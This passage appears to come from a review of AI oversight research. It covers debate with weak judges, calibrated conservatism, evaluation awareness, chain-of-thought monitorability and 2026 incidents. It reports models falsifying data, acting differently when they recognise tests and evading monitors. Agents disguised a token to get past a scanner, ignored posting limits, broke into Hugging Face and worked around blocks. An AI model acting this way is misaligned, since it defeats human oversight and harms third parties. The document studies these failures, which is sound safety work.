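Judge accuracy can also mislead because a judge can score well without supervising anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that believes whatever the model chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would score over 90% on them.

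They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. The model argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. If *p<sub>true</sub>* and *p<sub>false</sub>* are the probabilities that the judge gives to whichever answer the model is defending, the agent score difference is:

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{true} - \ln p_{false}$$

Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the model defend it, and the wrong answer 0.6 after hearing the model defend that. The score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29, so the model does better by being honest. But the judge would still believe the model in both cases, so it would be right only half the time. If the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0.7, the score would be about −0.34, and training on the judge's verdicts would reward lying.

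A small test with 100 maths problems used a different scoring rule, equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.24 alone, 1.37 to 1.42 with debate, and 0.28 to 0.37 with consultancy. Debate therefore raised the judge's score modestly, but consultancy, in which the judge questions a single persuasive model, lowered it sharply. The benchmark reports averages, so a method could score well and still reward an occasional disastrous lie.

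### Weak judges, from 2024 to now

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments with weak models as judges, covering mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Earlier studies had hidden a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, which gave debate an obvious way to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on Kenton and colleagues' broader set of tasks than in those earlier studies.

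Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. According to Recchia and colleagues, adding an opponent didn't consistently make judges more accurate overall. With an opponent, judges did better when the stronger model was wrong but worse when it was right, so an opponent can expose an error but can also persuade a judge to reject a correct answer.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, a strong model writes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

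| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

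The top two pairs have almost the same gap in ability, but debate helped only one of them. Debate helped most where the gaps were largest. In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked solutions much less often and tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead.

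When debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A company could therefore test whether its critic beats its judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before running full debates. The study had only five pairs, so it can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general capability. It also used code and logic puzzles, which are relatively easy to check.

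In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 57.6% figure matches 53 correct answers from 92 people, which is too small a sample to show that accuracy after a debate was better than guessing.

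Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they aren't a good test of a judge that needs help. Using several AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. In panels of identical models, the only judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than the only judge with the wrong answer was to correct it.

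In these experiments, the debaters don't practice against a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that used debate in training. In one, models became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker judge. In the other, models cheated less with debate than with ordinary AI feedback.

### When the supervisor knows what the model thinks

A supervisor that knows its supervisee is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues tested people for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

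In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options. The arguments made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

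In the second study, 106 people had more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions, read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same AI. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to be useful.

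After doing their research, people became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The questions were hard, and people might have found plausible evidence for a wrong answer even if no AI had suggested it. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study and two did very badly, but the group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answer held back the main study's participants.

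The results also cast doubt on an encouraging 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a model outperformed both the model and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions in that study and found that people did worse when their conversations went beyond one turn. People may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If so, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

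The studies used OpenAI models from 2023 and human supervisors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI supervisors. A tester can check for the same problem by having a supervisor judge some cases before it sees the supervisee's answer and others afterwards. If seeing the answer first makes the supervisor miss more errors, the designer should hide it for as long as possible. This may not be enough if the supervisor can guess the supervisee's answer.

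### Calibrated conservatism

Another approach is to limit what the stronger model may do when its supervisors flag concerns. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that doesn't require the supervisors to fully understand the model's work. The stronger model proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker supervisors then score every option.

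Let *U(a)* be the usefulness of action *a*, and *q<sub>i</sub>(a)* the score that supervisor *i* gives it. The system chooses the action with the highest value of:

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i \left|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\right|$$

Here *a<sub>0</sub>* is the fallback, and the sum measures how differently the supervisors score the action and the fallback. A larger *λ* makes the system more cautious. Suppose a thorough code change has a usefulness of 1.0, the fallback has a usefulness of 0.25, and the supervisors' scores for the two differ by a total of 2. At *λ* = 0.3, the thorough change has a value of 0.4, so the system chooses it over the fallback. At *λ* = 0.5, its value falls to 0 and the system chooses the fallback.

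After each action, the system learns whether it caused harm and adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{new} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha)$$

In this formula, *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, *α* is the harm rate the operator will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *η* = 0.3 and a target of 5%, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and one safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to undo the effect of one harmful action, so the rate settles at or below one in 20. The guarantee holds even if situations become more dangerous over time, provided the fallback is always safe and the supervisors can tell the fallback apart from other actions.

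The main experiment used 300 real programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each. The most thorough solution had a 50% chance of containing a vulnerability that the researchers had told the model to insert, and the least thorough served as the fallback. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution.

| Rule | Solutions used that had a planted vulnerability | Tasks solved |
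|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the supervisors' judgement seems to have contributed little. A system that ignored them, using the most thorough solution at random 9% of the time and the fallback otherwise, would also have a vulnerability rate of about 5%. It would solve about 13.5% of the tasks, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the calibrated method. The supervisors did not distinguish safe thorough solutions from dangerous ones well enough to let through many more of the safe ones than random selection would.

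In a second test, an agent played text games in which achieving a goal can conflict with behaving ethically, and a separate copy of the same model counted the ethical violations. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% with no restriction. The agent's average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

The method needs reliable feedback about harm after each action. In the programming experiment, the researchers knew where the vulnerabilities were because they had requested them. If a stronger model also hid half of its harmful actions from the feedback, the system would hold the observed harm rate at 5% while the true rate was 10%. The method also controls an average over many actions, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophic one, for which the paper recommends separate monitoring.

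### Can supervision keep pace?

The optimistic view is that checking remains easier than doing, and that supervisors improve along with the models they supervise. The gains from a single critique support this view, as does evidence from Engels and colleagues' games that judges and several other supervisors improved with general ability. If supervisors keep an advantage over equally capable supervisees, a chain of models, each supervising a slightly more capable one, could extend supervision to a much more capable model.

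On a pessimistic reading, errors become harder to see as models improve, and supervisors increasingly defer to models that are usually right. In support of this, strong models' mistakes are difficult to detect, and people who researched wrong answers became more convinced that they were correct. The encouraging results also come mostly from code, logic and mathematics, where checking is most likely to be easy.

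Both readings could be right for different kinds of work. Three experiments would help to tell them apart:

| Experiment | If checking stays easier | If supervision degrades |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the supervisor and task difficulty fixed, and use stronger supervisees | The supervisor catches a similar share of errors | It catches fewer |
| Make both models stronger and the tasks harder, but keep the gap the same | The share stays level | The share falls |
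| Give the supervisor more time or a critic | It catches more errors | It becomes more confident but no more accurate |

*Variation in Verification* suggests that the first experiment would have the pessimistic outcome. Engels and colleagues have come closest to running the second, but they kept their questions equally difficult. The third has produced both outcomes. A critic helped in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, while extra research left people more confident in wrong answers.

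The tests should include work that is hard to check, such as research proposals, but testers still need reliable ground truth. Experts could plant subtle flaws in sound proposals, or researchers could use predictions that later events will settle. Testers should also report how well the supervisor would have done by always accepting the supervisee's answer, since Recchia and colleagues' participants failed to beat that strategy.

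## Supervisees whose behaviour changes

A supervisor's test results depend partly on the supervisee, so a supervisor that passes with one supervisee may fail with the next, even if nobody changes the supervisor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of a coding agent's misconduct, mostly because the agent writes down what it is about to do. If the next version does the same things without writing them down, the monitor will catch far less.

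A supervisee's behaviour can vary between runs and shift during a long task. It can also change when the model believes that someone is testing it or that nobody is watching, and when its developer releases a new version.

### Changes between runs and within a run

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can do a task well a thousand times and badly once. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. They would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

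Rare misconduct also makes the supervisor harder to test. At Astra's rate, a tester who wanted 300 natural examples of falsified labels would need about 176,000 runs. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so about 830 runs would have been enough. As supervisees improve, testers therefore have to rely more on misconduct they plant or request.

Behaviour can also shift within a run. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). A monitor that stopped reading at the request for permission would have seen only careful behaviour. In some runs, Astra also made honest contributions to a simulated software project to win its developers'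 trust before trying to add malicious code. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the general problem that checks on single moments miss risk that accumulates across harmless-looking steps.

These figures show that an agent can become less cautious during a task, but not that misconduct becomes more likely as tasks get longer. To find that out, testers would have to compare how often misconduct occurs at different points in runs of different lengths.

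### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert misconduct. During an experimental training run, evaluation awareness (recognising a test) rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers detected it in the chain of thought, where the model wrote that it might be in a test. The increase was probably a by-product, since the training focused on capabilities.

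The study also tested whether this awareness affected the results. As Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evaluation Differential*, covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this kind of reasoning and decreased when they introduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. Training against covert behaviour made it rarer but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

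A hypothetical example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can distort a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a misconduct rate of 9.8%. The measured rate falls to 8.1% if it recognises 20.6% of tests, and to 5.4% if it recognises 50.6%. The model appears to improve even though its behaviour in real use has not changed.

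Some of the rates of awareness in developers' 2026 reports are high. The table includes only awareness that models expressed in words, and rates from different kinds of test aren't comparable.

| Model | Test | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
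| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding sessions | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's alignment tests | About 9% |

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the time was so short. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document on another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's awareness of being tested had made the tests unreliable.

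Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive coding, and under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI tried to remove the effect of awareness when comparing Astra and Sol by leaving out tasks where either model had expressed it. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. This is reassuring, but the comparison may still include runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

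Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may behave carelessly if it thinks nothing around it is real. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's challenges were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognised a simulation, its attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. However, the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

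OpenAI distinguishes between a model that only thinks about how someone will grade or monitor it and one that acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the result. A second model reads the chain of thought to judge which has happened. It has to infer from the text whether the thoughts influenced the action, so its judgement is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes the first model's awareness of being graded or monitored.

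### Why an average can't reveal the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly. If *P<sub>T</sub>* is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P<sub>D</sub>* its rate in conditions like ordinary use, the evaluation differential is:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

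They also prove that a single average over both conditions can't reveal the differential. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test-like run and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, both models average 50%, but their differentials are 100 percentage points and zero. Finding the differential requires comparing the two conditions, much as some data leaks can't be seen by any monitor that reads only one transcript.

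The tester therefore has to present the same task in both conditions and score them separately. This is difficult when a task has no ordinary version, as with a competitive benchmark. The judge also has to be equally strict in both conditions, or it could create a false difference. A supervisor also needs separate scores for each condition, because if a supervisee misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real, transcripts from obvious tests may contain almost none of the cases that its monitor has to catch.

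### What happens to checking when people stop watching

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) combines a conceptual argument with an empirical audit of public documents. It didn't test any agents, so it doesn't show whether they behave worse without supervision. Shi and DiFranzo call their argument the reduced-supervision paradox. They argue that agents become more useful as people watch them less, while accountability depends more on the software that replaces human supervision.

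For the audit, they read 46 research papers and 17 other documents about AI agents, and recorded which safeguards each one clearly described.

| What the document clearly described | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
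| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

A second call to the same model did not automatically count as an independent checker. Most of the other documents mentioned checks but didn't make clear when they happened or what evidence the checker saw. One person did the coding, and the researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail. The counts cover only what the documents make public, so they can't show how many deployed agents lack these safeguards. They do suggest that an outsider would struggle to find out whether a supervisor steps in before an agent acts or reads about the action afterwards.

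### Chain-of-thought monitorability

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from the model's written reasoning. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, it depends on both the model and the monitor. Releasing a new model can therefore reduce monitorability even if the monitor stays the same.

OpenAI builds on evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds, in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning without seeing the final answer:

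- Intervention: the tester changes something in the input, such as adding a hint, and checks whether it changes the model's behaviour. The monitor has to find evidence of that influence in the reasoning.
- Process: the model solves a problem with a known set of solution paths, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to find the necessary steps.
- Outcome property: the monitor has to predict something about the final response, such as whether it is harmful.

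For the last kind, the score is the geometric mean of the detection rate, *D*, and the share of good cases passed, 1 − *F*:

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{D(1-F)}$$

A monitor that detects 90% of the bad cases and passes 40% of the good ones scores 60% on this measure, compared with 65% on balanced accuracy. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, compared with 50% on balanced accuracy.

Intervention tests are harder to interpret because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. For this reason, *Learning to Be Monitored* warns that a higher score on one common measure doesn't necessarily mean the monitor has become better at detecting the hint's effects.

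OpenAI also compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. In standard evaluations, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misconduct than Sol's, and when tests told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and is still investigating why monitorability fell.

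Shorter output doesn't seem to explain the whole decline in Astra's monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so writing less could explain some of it. But the news site The Stack quotes OpenAI as finding lower scores "across most output token lengths", even for monitors that also saw the actions (*OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

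OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. Part of that evidence depends on the ability that declined. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI looked for misconduct by judging the chain of thought, and flagged Astra 34 times for serious misconduct and Sol 73 times. If the monitor detected Astra's misconduct slightly less than half as often as Sol's, both models could have misbehaved equally often. Weaker detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given the results of tests that score actions. In one of these, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

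Other developers report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning remains readable. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned in July 2025 that the current level of visibility was not guaranteed to last.

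Davies and Bearman break monitorability into five conditions, each with a measure that developers could publish:

| Condition | What to publish or provide |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
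| The reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Results from several tests, because no single test catches every kind of mismatch |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reading the reasoning helps | The monitor's performance with and without it |

These measures can show where a monitor has started to fail. If the reasoning has become unreadable, for example, a better prompt for the monitor may not help much. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes all five measures, although at least one company has published each measure. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

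### What the UK's oversight report expects

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines how oversight in general could weaken. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. It concludes that current methods largely work, but depend on properties of today's models that may not last.

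The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places a supervisor can look for evidence: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions in the world, and its communication with other agents. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, some of which are already visible. For example, models could store memories as numbers that people can't read, or continue to learn between sessions, which would make earlier test results out of date.

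The report's likelihood ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. The experts also disagree on several questions:

- Will models move their reasoning out of text and into their internal activity? If so, monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- Can developers prevent enough harm by monitoring and restricting actions? If they can, a loss of visible reasoning matters less.
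- Do tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence? Evaluation awareness is one reason to doubt it.
- If developers train a model to be honest or to show its reasoning, will it still do so in real use?

OpenAI's findings suggest that the second answer depends on the type of misconduct. Its monitors could detect many highly destructive actions without access to any reasoning, but a monitor given only the work may be unable to tell deliberately poor research from honest failure.

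Taylor and colleagues recommend using several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They also advise developers not to train models against the most informative source of evidence, so that it remains an independent check. They say developers should state which properties their safety claims depend on and keep measuring them, so that the arguments for those claims "do not silently expire".

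### How much a perfect score proves

The following figures are an illustration. A company gives a monitor 300 transcripts that contain misconduct, and the monitor flags them all. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, but only for cases like the ones it tested.

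Suppose the supervisee's next version produces a new kind of misconduct, which accounts for 10% of its bad transcripts, and the monitor misses half of these. Even if it misses only 1% of the familiar kind, its overall miss rate is now:

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$$

The 300 original cases couldn't have warned the company about this, because none of them contained the new kind of misconduct.

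The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 transcripts came from 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the monitor always gave the same verdict on a given scenario, the company would have only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 9.5%.

Tests of Astra show how much a result can depend on the cases used. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of the UK institute's simulated challenges. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI acknowledges that seeing no attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. These figures measure the supervisee's conduct, but the same caution applies to a monitor's miss rate.

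### Validating a supervisor again

Testers need repeated runs to reveal misconduct that occurs once in hundreds of attempts, and varied scenarios to show whether the supervisor can recognise misconduct in different forms. A test report should give both the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario, because "300 cases" could mean 300 scenarios or one scenario run 300 times.

Some of the cases should also be new each time, because developers may have adjusted the supervisor to do well on the old ones and the supervisee may have learned to recognise them. OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra couldn't have learned their particular cases. One of them recorded what an agent did after a supervising model blocked one of its actions. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. New cases can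 also come from use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that people find purposes for a system that nobody anticipated before its release.

Every update to the supervisee calls for another test of the monitor, though not always a full one. As in the job-analysis example, testing on 59 new bad cases would probably expose a miss rate of 5%. But a monitor that still misses only 1% has about a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59, so a single miss is a reason to run the full test rather than reject the monitor. The shorter test must include transcripts from the new version of the supervisee, or it will only show whether the monitor still works on the old one.

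A company may not know that an update has happened. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that hospitals can't always tell when a vendor has changed a model. To catch these updates, a company can run the short test on a schedule and look for changes across all its uses of the model. In an example from the paper, three hospital tasks each have a few cases of missing information. The errors look unimportant separately, but together they show that the model fails on long inputs.

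A supervisor should also report when a case is unlike those in its tests. Ordinary software can do some of this by checking for a new version number, an unfamiliar tool, missing reasoning or a transcript longer than any in the test set. To test whether the supervisor itself recognises unfamiliar cases, a tester can leave one kind of misconduct out of its examples and instructions, then count how often it reports those cases as unfamiliar. The test should also include familiar cases, to count how often the supervisor reports them needlessly. Supervisors may not do this reliably, since Xu's monitors rarely reported that they couldn't tell, even when the transcript didn't contain the answer.

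In the illustration, suppose the monitor refers 80% of cases of the new kind to a person who judges them correctly, and still misses half of the rest. The overall miss rate then falls from 5.9% to 1.9%. Referral works only if the monitor can detect the difference. A new version that omits the incriminating sentence may produce transcripts that look familiar, so the update itself has to trigger a new test.

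## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026

Which runs a supervisor reads, what it is allowed to stop, and whether anyone acts on its alerts all affect how well it performs in daily use, but tests usually leave these factors out. OpenAI's accounts of two episodes from 2026 cover all three.

### A monitor for a long-running model

OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on required posting to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and posted the results there. In another task, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model disguised the token to stop the scanner recognising it, and told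 the user what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could approve every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. The company then added a monitor that checks whole transcripts for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The user can resume a session that the monitor pauses by mistake, so the final decision rests with the person who asked for the work and presumably wants it finished.

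Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of tasks, and the model didn't always repeat its misconduct in the replay.

The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out, so it did no harm, but a test of whether the monitor recognises destructive commands should count it as a serious miss. OpenAI has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which could also have made them miss more. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention for several weeks after it restored access, though that finding depends partly on the same monitor.

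### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, its staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a specified flaw to break into a program. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat.

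Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test would score them. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

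METR's agreed scope did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the record of who noticed what comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
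| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after agents had overloaded a shared server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and replaced the server; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the attack |

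The alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and six days after the attack ended. It concerned activity that was not part of the attack. OpenAI made the connection to the attack when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The report doesn't mention any OpenAI alert about the attack while it was happening.

The report is less clear about which AI monitors were running. OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work, and that the agents ran without the reviewing model it offers to customers. It also says what its current monitor would have caught "if" that monitor had been running, which implies that it wasn't. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cybersecurity tools that raised the alerts used language models.

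### Coverage, response and authority

The clearest failure was in coverage. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor reading that reasoning might not have needed exceptional ability to catch it. The monitor would also have had many chances, because more than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor caught one such run in ten, and its misses were independent, it would have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. The real chance would have been lower, because a monitor that misses something in one run tends to miss it in other runs of the same model.

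But the company had warnings even without such a monitor. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a shared server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or its importance. A better detector wouldn't have fixed this, because responders had the information but it didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

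We don't know why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought such behaviour was normal in a hacking test, in which case they needed clearer criteria for when to intervene. Or they may have doubted that they had the authority to stop the run, in which case they needed clearer powers. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for containing essentially no reasoning from employees, which we would need to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end a run, so this was perhaps unclear before.

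The agents didn't alert a human either. METR searched all its transcripts and found no attempts, and between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Designers could give agents a reporting channel, but this incident gives little reason to expect agents to use it.

### AI analysts and altered transcripts

The incident is weak evidence of how capable OpenAI's monitors are, since they apparently weren't watching. METR's investigation is more informative, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

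METR found these analysts useful but often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocuous description. One analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

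Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of its analysts lying, but couldn't rule it out. A different model might have been less inclined to see events from the attackers' side, though METR didn't test this.

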